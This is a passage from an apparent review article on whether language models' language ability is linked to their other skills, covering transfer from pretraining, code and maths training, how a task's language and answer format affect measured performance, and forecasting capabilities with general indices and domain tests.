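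The result depended on whether GPT-2 could change during training. With GPT-2 frozen, pretrained parameters beat random ones on all ten familiar datasets and all seven new ones. This isn't a fair test of language pretraining, because freezing random parameters harms the system so much that removing the language model altogether always worked better. The frozen pretrained model had lower error than both the frozen random model and the system without a language model on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones.

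When all the parameters could change, pretrained models beat randomly initialized ones on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. Those 12 wins out of 17 suggest that pretraining helps, but 17 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 7% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the systems a written description of each dataset and its statistics. A pretrained model can already read such a description, while a randomly initialized one must first learn what the words mean. Informative prompts consistently improved the forecasts, so part of the pretrained models' advantage may come from reading about the data rather than from skill with numbers. That would link forecasting to language ability, but only when the input includes English.

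*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as mixed. It warns that a study which removes the language model but also changes the encoder, the data preparation or the amount of tuning tests a different system. By this standard, the fairest test changes only the starting parameters.

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, compared pretrained and random starts for Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. They divided the range of each series into 1,024 levels and trained the model to predict the next levels, with no written description. When all the parameters could change, the model needed 6.8 times as many training steps from a random start as from a pretrained one to reach the same error. The advantage of pretraining was largest early in training and may have been smaller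 by the end.

### Whether meaning or sequence structure carries over

Roger and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from how language models represent sequences, not from what they know about the world. Prose and many number series both have repetition, trends and long-range connections. A network that has learned to represent these patterns in text may reuse those representations for numbers.

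To test this, they had the frozen model read 1,920 passages from Wikipedia. At each token, they took a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, using the same weights for every token and passage, so each passage produced a curve. They adjusted the weights to make the curves resemble real series, such as traffic or weather measurements, without pairing any passage with a particular series. They then matched each curve to the most similar of 10,000 real series.

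The curves matched 686 different series. They matched only 54 when the network's parameters were random, and only four when random tokens replaced Wikipedia. The trained model's activity therefore varies in many realistic ways as it reads real text.

The researchers also used the curves for forecasting. Given the first half of a real series, they found the Wikipedia curve whose first half was most similar and used that curve's second half as the prediction. The average squared error was 16% lower than that of repeating the last observed value. However, repeating the last value is a very weak forecast, and it was still more accurate in 63% of cases. The average error fell because the method did much better on a minority of series with trends or sudden shifts.

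This experiment and the comparison behind the 6.8-fold saving both test language only against randomness, so neither shows whether a network pretrained on code, music or a Markov chain would do as well. If it did, the benefit would come from structure that language shares with other sequences.

Numendil (2022), a writer on the forum LessWrong, had proposed something close to this in *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, after the first results from Lu and Reid. Numendil suggested that well-trained transformers all have parameters in the same small region of the possible settings, whatever their task. Most of the training from scratch would then go into reaching that region rather than learning the task. A commenter, DanArmak, concluded that a property which transfers to so many domains can't be specific to language.

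The proposal fits the faster training in Reid's and Roger's experiments. It fits the reinforcement-learning controls even better, since meaningless tokens were enough to produce the benefit. It fits less well with the image network that scored 3.7 after extensive pretraining. Numendil labelled the idea speculative, and the later evidence supports only a weaker version, in which several kinds of pretraining make some later tasks easier to learn.

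### From music and brackets to language

If general sequence structure carries over, training on sequences without words should also help with language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested this in *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020). They trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, on music or Java code, and then measured how well the networks predicted human language. Both helped, although neither shared any vocabulary with the test language.

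They also used two sets of strings made of paired artificial brackets. The pairs nested inside each other in one set, as phrases do in a sentence, but not in the other. The two sets helped equally, so the networks may have benefited from learning that distant tokens can depend on each other, without learning anything about nesting.

Hu, Petty and colleagues extended the method to transformers in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). Before ordinary pretraining, they trained models briefly on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow precise rules, such as correctly matched brackets. Languages with hierarchical dependencies reduced the later loss on English more than other formal languages did, and improved the models' grammar. This first stage let a model with a billion parameters, trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of English, reach the same loss with a third fewer tokens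 in total.

In this experiment, training on the formal language lowered the loss more than training on the same amount of additional natural language, so the gain can't come simply from a longer training run. Attention heads that developed during the bracket stage also remained important for the model's performance on grammar tests, which is direct evidence that the model reused those heads when it learned grammar.

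This result fits Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's finding that OLMo-2 learned to match brackets before it learned much grammar. Hu's experiment shows that practice with brackets can help a model learn grammar, but not that an ordinary model needs such practice, since English has plenty of nested phrases of its own. The training runs were also short, at 1.6 billion tokens compared with nearly 6 trillion for Olmo 3, and the benefit of practicing with brackets first may be much smaller in a longer run.

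The evidence from both directions points to shared structure more than to shared meaning. Training on meaningless sequences of brackets helps models with English, and where researchers compared the two, training on meaningless data helped with numerical tasks about as much as training on English did. This would be a weak link between language and other skills, because both could benefit from learning the same general structure without language ability itself improving the other skills.

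### Code in the training mix

Developers usually mix prose, code and other text from the beginning of training, rather than training on one kind of data and then another. The proportions affect what the model can do.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained a program to predict each model's score on 12 benchmarks from its size, its amount of training text and other design choices. Including the other design choices reduced the error on every benchmark, by 28% on Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and by about 15% on the programming test HumanEval.

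The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful facts for predicting a model's scores. The researchers estimated its influence with Shapley values, which measure how much a prediction changes when the program is given one fact about a model, averaged over the different orders in which it could be given all the facts. A larger share of code raised the predicted score on HumanEval but lowered it on Lambada and on three tests of science questions and common sense. Above roughly 20–25% code, the expected programming gains were large, but scores on the language benchmarks began to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest 15–25% as a good balance.

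Some of this apparent trade-off between language and code may arise because the added code takes the place of other text. In a training set of 1 trillion tokens, raising the share of code from 10% to 30% cuts everything else from 900 billion tokens to 700 billion. A model could then do worse on Lambada because it was trained on less prose, even if the code itself did no harm. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the amount of prose fixed while adding code, and compare the result with that of adding the same amount of some other text.

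The comparison is also observational, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A company that trains on a lot of code may be building a programming assistant and may also choose its prose differently. The study cites controlled experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues and by Petty and colleagues, in which training on code improved some reasoning scores. These are better evidence that code can help with tasks outside programming. However, code contains explicit procedures as well as formal grammar, and better reasoning after training on it doesn't imply better English.

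None of the 12 benchmarks tests grammar alone. Lambada comes closest to measuring language itself, but its task, guessing the last word of a passage, often requires following the story. The results are therefore better evidence of how training on code affects a model's use of language than of whether it changes the model's formal competence.

### Training on mathematics after pretraining

Post-training allows a cleaner test because researchers can start from the same finished model and change only the later training. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics showed little improvement on the other tasks.

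The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to explain why, so they trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The versions trained with reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of tasks, while the supervised versions often lost general abilities.

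The difference probably comes from how much each method changes the model. Example solutions may use wording that the model would rarely produce, and supervised training pushes it to imitate that wording even where it doesn't matter to the mathematics. Reinforcement learning starts from text the model already tends to produce. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training changed the model's internal representations and the words it used much more than reinforcement learning did, which supports this explanation.

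So the same subject matter can help or harm other skills, depending on the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics avoided most of the loss of general ability that can follow mathematics training, so that loss isn't evidence that mathematics and language compete for the same parts of the network. The model may also have become better at checking its work or at continuing through several steps, which would help in science and programming too. The successful transfer therefore isn't evidence that mathematics improves language.

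Narrow training on code can also damage language modelling. In the thesis proposal *On the Developmental Science of Language Models*, Liu (2025) fine-tuned small models on Python and then measured their loss on ordinary web pages. The models lost some of their ability to predict those pages, but this doesn't show that their grammar got worse.

Huan's tests have a similar gap, because they measure functional but not formal competence. Running BLiMP on Qwen3-14B before and after each kind of mathematics training would show whether formal competence also changed.

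## How the wording and language of a task change the skill shown

Almost every test described so far presents a task in text and scores a text answer. A model can have the skill being tested and still fail because it misreads the question or writes its answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. Here, "skill" means what the model can work out, and "channel" means everything that carries the problem into the model and the answer back out, including the language of the instructions, the notation and the answer format.

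Trouble with a task's instructions or answer format can make two unrelated skills look linked. Suppose two models can each find the best move in 80% of positions in some game, but one handles the instructions and answer format correctly 95% of the time and the other only 60%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the models will score 76% and 48%. If the second model also has weaker grammar, grammar and game scores will rise together, even though the models are equally good at the game. Unlike a correlation caused by scale, this one comes from the test itself.

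### The same games in eight languages

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) varied the language while keeping the model fixed by having each model play against itself, with each side receiving the game in a different language. The study ran 518,400 matches across three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, six games and eight languages. Native speakers checked the translations. Moves had the same format in every language, so "[4]" always marked the centre square in tic-tac-toe.

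For each pair of languages, the researchers subtracted one language's losses from its wins and divided by the number of games. They then averaged each language's margins over its seven opponents. The language gap is the difference between the best and worst averages. It would be close to 0 if language made no difference, and it can't exceed 2.

| Game | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
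| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Simple Tak (connecting two sides of a board) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. A gap of 1.48 is very large. For example, a model would have this gap if it won 87% of its games in its best language and 13% in its worst, with no draws.

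Cheng and colleagues don't explain why Colonel Blotto is so sensitive, but its rules suggest a reason. In each round, both players divide exactly 20 troops among three fields, in the form "[A7 B7 C6]", and whoever wins more fields wins the round. An allocation that adds up to 19 or 21 is invalid, and a player who fails to correct an invalid move loses the whole game. A model that left 5% of its allocations invalid would forfeit about 37% of nine-round games. Slightly worse arithmetic or attention to instructions in one language could therefore make a model lose many games.

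Kuhn poker has only three cards and four possible actions, and the prompt lists the legal ones. Luck also decides many rounds, since the player with the king wins whenever neither side folds. Large differences in behaviour can therefore have little effect on the results. Qwen3 bluffed with the jack, the lowest card, 22.5% of the time in Spanish and 47.4% in Arabic, yet its language gap was only 0.13. Ministral 3 also had a small gap, although 20.9% of its actions in Hebrew and 8.8% in Chinese were invalid. So invalid moves may not fully explain the Blotto results either. Counting the uncorrected allocations in each language would help settle this.

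Nim shows more clearly where the skill is lost. Players take objects from piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. A perfect strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. The games started with piles of 3, 4 and 5, which are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the one winning move is to take two objects from the pile of 3.

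Gemma 4 found this move at least 99.2% of the time in every language. Qwen3 found it in 80.8% of games in English, 24.6% in French and 4.0% in Hebrew. Qwen3's reasoning mentioned the strategy slightly more often in French than in English, so its difficulty in French was carrying out the strategy. In Arabic, Ministral 3 rarely mentioned the strategy, and 70% of its mentions came from the 3.7% of games in which it switched to a Latin script while reasoning. It could evidently retrieve the strategy but seldom did so in Arabic.

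Changing only the language of the reasoning can restore much of the lost performance. German was Gemma 4's weakest language at tic-tac-toe, with an average margin of −0.22. When the model received the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it got entirely in English. So it could read the German board well enough to play. It also scored higher in German than in five of the other seven languages on a reading-comprehension test, so poor German in general doesn't explain the weakness.

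Within each model, margins correlated with scores on that reading test at between 0.71 and 0.79 across the eight languages. This links language ability to the skill shown, but since the model's parameters are the same in every language, the link is to how well the model can use its skill in a particular language. Eight languages is also a small sample, and those with better scores generally have more text on the web.

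The models were small, and larger models may have smaller gaps between languages, though even the small Gemma 4 played Nim equally well in all eight. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on puzzles that require a procedure rather than knowledge. It reports that differences between languages appeared only on very long reasoning problems, but that the best models had not cleanly eliminated them.

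### Tests that ask for more than the skill

The answer format can also hide a skill. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the idea of a task demand from research on children. A task demand makes a test harder without being part of the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

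They compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test analogical reasoning, they gave the models a pattern of digits to complete. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the missing digits. In the less demanding version, the researchers checked which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability. To test grammar, they asked the model which of two sentences was more correct in the more demanding version, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences in the less demanding one, as BLiMP does.

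Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions, and the difference was larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among the Pythia models, however, the difference hardly changed with size. One OLMo model also showed abilities earlier in training when tested on the less demanding versions. A skill that seems to appear suddenly may therefore have been there before the model could handle the test.

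However, guessing could produce the same pattern in the analogy test. A model with no skill will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided, so the easier format helps weak models most. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both versions. Of these two tests, though, only the analogies measured a skill outside language.

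The usual correction for guessing is

corrected score = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *a* is the accuracy and *g* is the accuracy expected from guessing. A score of 60% on a two-option test becomes 20%, while 60% on a test where guessing is useless stays at 60%. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) audited 20 studies of what models lose when researchers damage them. It found that missing corrections for chance, and comparisons that changed the scoring rule along with the task, were recurring problems. Some apparent dissociations between skills may therefore be differences between answer formats.

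In later tests, format still affected the scores of more capable models. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply under format constraints. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) compared English and Bengali versions of the same tests. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 29.5 percentage points lower in Bengali when the scoring program required an exact match, but only 8.9 points lower when another model judged the answers. It broke the required format in 24.7% of its Bengali answers and 0.9% of its English ones.

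A simpler answer format isn't always better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a training method that seemed to reduce common-sense scores by 3.0 points in all 12 models trained with it. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and accepted only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, so they withdrew the claim. But the letter-only format cut the original model's score on logic problems to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because those problems require intermediate steps. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) likewise found that different tasks suit different answer formats, and that even ten worked examples often failed to make up for an unsuitable format.

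### Whether there is a stable skill behind the channel

The distinction between skill and channel assumes that a model has one underlying skill that the prompt reveals or hides. The informal sorting experiment that janus described in reply to nostalgebraist's post shows why this may be wrong. GPT-3 sorted 28% of the five-number lists correctly from a plain description, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% from a prompt that resembled Python documentation and contained no solved examples.

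The documentation prompt added no information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort short lists but couldn't always access the ability. nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3 might have no general sorting method and could instead be combining compressed memories of many programming tutorials, which usually show short lists before and after sorting. If so, a prompt that looked like a tutorial would help produce the skill, and 76% would be no closer to GPT-3's "true" sorting ability than 28%. Longer lists would help distinguish the two explanations, since a general method should handle them better than memories of short examples would.

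### Why probable answers are easier to produce

The wording of the correct answer can affect whether a model produces it, even if the model understands the task and knows the format. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

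They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, P(input | output) measures how well a possible message fits the coded text, and P(output) measures how common that message is as ordinary text. Only one message fits exactly, so a perfect decoder can ignore P(output). But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so P(output) can influence its answer.

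Suppose the coded sentence says "their names were chanted". The model assigns "chanted" a score of 0.9 for how well it fits the code and "changed" a score of 0.1, but it also assigns "changed" 20 times the probability of appearing in such a sentence. Multiplying gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 2 for "changed", so the model outputs the wrong word. If it decoded more precisely, with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the products would be 0.99 and 0.2, and it would output the right word. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake with "chanted".

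The same effect appears in tasks with numerical answers. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10, which are more common in text than the numbers around them. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text than with how large it is (0.84 versus 0.70 in absolute value).

This is a direct link between the statistics of language and a non-language skill. Separate circuits for arithmetic and grammar wouldn't prevent it, because both contribute to the same next-token probabilities. Grammar may play a part too, since McCoy and colleagues made their least probable sentences by shuffling the words. But the link doesn't mean that better language ability always improves the other skill, because a strong expectation of ordinary English helps a model decode ordinary sentences but makes odd ones harder to decode.

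McCoy and colleagues also found that models do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. GPT-4 decoded at least half the shift-cipher messages for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, but under 3% for every other shift. It was good at calculating (9/5)*x* + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and poor at (7/5)*x* + 31. This is better evidence that practice matters than that these skills are linked to language, because a network trained only on equations would probably also do better on the formula that appeared more often in its training data.

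Training for reasoning reduces these effects without removing them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared on the original tests but returned on harder ones, such as sorting words that all began with "i". A task can also remain harder for the model when its accuracy is high, since o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words but used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms, which people rarely use.

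o1 is now two years old, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current models. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that improbable answers are harder, not that models can't produce them. A model that can write and run a short program could decode any shift with the same procedure.

### Testing the skill apart from the channel

In *Language models and the ineffable*, Trott points out that researchers can't practically test a text-only model for an ability unless they can express the task in text. Some abilities may be hard or impossible to put into words. People recognise faces easily, for example, but struggle to describe them. Trott doesn't claim that models have hidden abilities of this kind.

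He also describes the opposite problem. If researchers can express a task in text, a model might learn the right responses from text without the knowledge or experience that people use. In the extreme case, it could memorise every question and answer. Chess and arithmetic avoid the first problem because their notation fully describes the task, but a correct answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

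A better test would measure the channel as well as the skill. Nim would suit this, because the rules are simple and a program can identify every winning move:

1. Choose positions at several levels of difficulty, including ones unlikely to appear in tutorials.
2. Present each position in several languages, as computer code, and as bare numbers after a few solved examples. Ask for the move both as free text and as a choice from a list.
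3. Add a control question to every version that uses the same channel but needs almost no skill, such as repeating the pile sizes or writing down a move that the prompt names.
4. Correct the scores for guessing, and balance the positions so that the winning moves are equally probable as text.
5. Compare the scores for finding the winning move with the scores on the control questions.

Suppose a model finds the winning move 80% of the time in English and 30% in Hebrew. Control questions test whether it can read the position and write a move in each language. If it answers 98% of them correctly in English but only 38% in Hebrew, trouble reading or writing Hebrew can explain nearly all of the difference, since 80/98 and 30/38 are both about 0.8. If it answers 95% of the Hebrew controls correctly, the difficulty must arise between reading the position and writing the move. Asking it to reason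 in English about the Hebrew prompt would then show whether the language of its reasoning is responsible.

With open models, researchers could also look for the answer in the internal activations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that linear probes could read the correct count of repeated words from the activations of all five models tested, but only two of the models reliably gave it as their answer. A test of the outputs alone would have missed that the other three also represented the correct count.

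Researchers could then compare the corrected Nim scores with BLiMP scores across many models of similar scale. If models with better grammar still played better, difficulty with the instructions or the answer format probably wouldn't explain the link. But if the models' Nim rankings still changed with the format after these corrections, there might be no single Nim skill to compare with grammar.

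## What the answer means for where researchers look

Researchers who test a new model have limited time and money, so they have to choose what to measure. If other skills closely follow language ability, a few broad tests will predict most of them. If not, researchers need separate tests for each domain, and they also have to search for skills that nobody has thought to test.

Ranking models by general ability can give the wrong order for a specific skill such as chess. Carlini found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess much better than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the stronger model in most other respects.

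### How much a correlated measure is worth

If models' scores on some skill have a standard deviation of 20 points, a tester with no other information about a new model would guess the average score and typically be wrong by about 20 points. If the tester also knows the model's score on a broad measure that correlates with the skill at *r*, the typical error shrinks to √(1 − *r*²) times that size.

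| Correlation with the skill | Share of the spread left unexplained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95% | 19.1 points |
| 0.50 | 87% | 17.3 points |
| 0.73 | 68% | 13.7 points |
| 0.90 | 44% | 8.7 points |
| 0.98 | 20% | 4.0 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, predicting from the broad measure leaves 44% of the error from guessing the average. At 0.5, the broad measure is only slightly better than guessing the average. A tester needs a correlation of about 0.87 to halve the error.

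This matters most for skills that are dangerous only at a high level. Suppose a skill becomes dangerous two standard deviations above the average, and a new model is one standard deviation above average on the broad measure. If the two correlate at 0.9 and follow a bell curve, the model has about a 0.6% chance of reaching the dangerous level. If they correlate at 0.5, the chance is about 4%, because the best guess for the skill is lower but much less certain.

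Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. Its single index of general capability had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. At 0.46, the index leaves about 89% of the spread (standard deviation) in benchmark scores unexplained, although the formula applies only roughly to rank correlations. Epoch AI calculates the index from these same benchmarks, which raises the correlations, so the index's correlation with a skill outside the collection could well be lower.

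Epoch AI also warns that these figures depend on the range of models included. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Testers usually want to compare a new model with other recent ones. If an index correlates with a skill at 0.9 across all models, but recent models are only a third as spread out on the index, the correlation among them will be about 0.57.

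### Tracking a single number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed attempt to follow progress with one number. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the expected score rises from 25% for a model with a capability of 140 to 72% for one at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the expected score rises only from 39% to 59% over the same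 range.

Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations in progress.

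The index isn't a measure of language ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind it. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks made up 80% of its weight, and they cover areas such as science, mathematics, programming and games, with no separate test of grammar. So even if the index predicted every other skill well, that wouldn't show that a grammar test could do the same. Grammar scores would be poor predictors anyway, because models come close to the maximum early in training.

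Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively poor at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Claude. The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

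The post describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and didn't also get exceptional mathematics.

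In a deep world, a rise in the index would be a warning of better performance on side quests, even at skills nobody had trained. In a contingent world, a skill could improve sharply because one company had bought data for it, with little change in the index. Skills that nobody had paid for would mostly stay the same.

### Forecasting from a general measure

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, measured how much a general score helps forecast benchmark scores. Some of their methods predicted benchmark scores directly from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Others used one of these inputs to predict a general score with a straight line, then converted that to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One general score was the first principal component of the other benchmarks. Another was the Elo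 rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' replies they prefer.

The researchers sorted 38 models by date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the later ones. For the best models of each period, the typical errors in percentage points were:

| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
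| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the error of forecasts from release date by about a third, but there were few leading models and the researchers warn that the errors are noisy. All six target benchmarks were question-answering or instruction-following tests, so the backtest doesn't show that the method works for very different skills.

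Pimpale and colleagues then forecast the performance of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. They used Elo ratings because almost every leading model had one, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. They forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and 87% with the best available tools. For Cybench, a set of security problems, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

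The gap between the two software forecasts suggests a limit on any single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best publicly known set-up. That 29-point difference within one model is several times the typical error in the backtest. The forecasts are also very imprecise. The researchers expected agents to match human experts at machine-learning research tasks around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

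### Testing one domain at a time

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems separately in each domain. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes work on more than 30 advanced systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

AISI's cyber results show how quickly progress in a domain can exceed a forecast. AISI measures the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second, so plans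 based on the November estimate would have been badly wrong even before the new models arrived.

This doesn't establish that cyber skill has diverged from general ability. AISI compared its results with its own earlier trends, not with an index of general ability. It also used results from METR, a research nonprofit, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. That is close to its figure for cyber tasks, so both skills may have risen with general ability. The cyber tests were also near the limit of what they could measure, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two new models solved nearly all of them.

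In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned against inferring other capabilities from its cyber results. This was listed as a limitation, and it meant only that AISI had tested nothing else. But the results show that how a model compares with others can differ even between two kinds of cyber test. On short tasks testing specific skills, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI can't tell whether models stall in these attacks because they lack the security skill for the next step or because they can't keep a long plan going. It also has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so the second comparison is less reliable.

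In practice the two approaches overlap. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering, and the cyber index uses benchmarks that the general index does not. Researchers could sensibly use the general index to predict each domain score, then investigate the models whose actual scores are far from the prediction. They would still have to run the domain tests to find those models.

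### Searching for skills nobody has named

Both approaches depend on existing tests. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that current collections of benchmarks aren't broad or diverse enough to represent the whole range of cognitive tasks, and that this is partly why researchers disagree about how many factors underlie models' scores. A skill can't appear as a factor if no benchmark measures it.

Researchers can find such skills by exploring a base model without a fixed task, letting it continue many kinds of text and noting anything unexpected. Most tests use chat models, and chat training often discourages the guesses that would reveal what a model can infer. In one anecdote, the GPT-4 base model identified a writer from the draft he was using it to extend. In another, a programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after a couple of rounds it produced a link to her draft,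 including her name.

Recognising an author would help a model predict the next words, just as Chess-GPT's information about players' strength would help it predict their moves. But the examples of models recognising authors are isolated stories, with no count of how often the model named the wrong person. To test the skill, researchers could give a model unpublished passages by many writers and compare its success rate with that of a simple guess based on the topic. Recognising authors also wouldn't count as a side quest, because it depends on natural language.

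Automated search can cover a wider range of tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Cong Lu, Hu and Clune used one model to propose new tasks for itself or another model. With models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the method generated thousands of distinct tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of areas of strength and failure. Human judges largely agreed with the automatic scoring.

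This method finds a skill only if the first model proposes the task and presents it in a form that brings out the skill. The first model might propose chess and still miss gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's ability, which depended on the full record of a game. A person exploring freely may stumble on a format like that, but can try far fewer tasks.

Researchers could also start from the training data. In *Position*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) distinguish several meanings of "emergent" ability, one of which is a skill the model learned from its training data without the developers' knowledge. If emergence means that, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web. They find it unsurprising that ChatGPT can produce plausible chess moves, since the web contains so many game records. A catalogue of the unusual kinds of text in a training set would suggest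 skills to test, but it wouldn't predict how well the model had learned them. Rogers and Luccioni point out that no method yet relates the amount of evidence in the data to a particular output.

Knowing the training data would also help with an experiment that Epoch AI proposes. Researchers would test models on an unusual skill, using questions that no model has trained on, and see whether the scores follow general capability. This is difficult because nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for their models. Open models such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would largely avoid this problem, but there are fewer of them to compare.

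### What linguistics can contribute

The evidence for separate mechanisms gives linguists a smaller part in explaining what models can do than they would have if language ability governed the other skills. Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence implies that testers shouldn't treat good prose as evidence of reasoning, or a failed sum as evidence of poor grammar. Han and colleagues' lesions support this advice, since some damaged formal competence while mostly sparing functional competence, and others did the reverse. Testers who follow it need to score the two separately, and linguists know how to measure formal competence.

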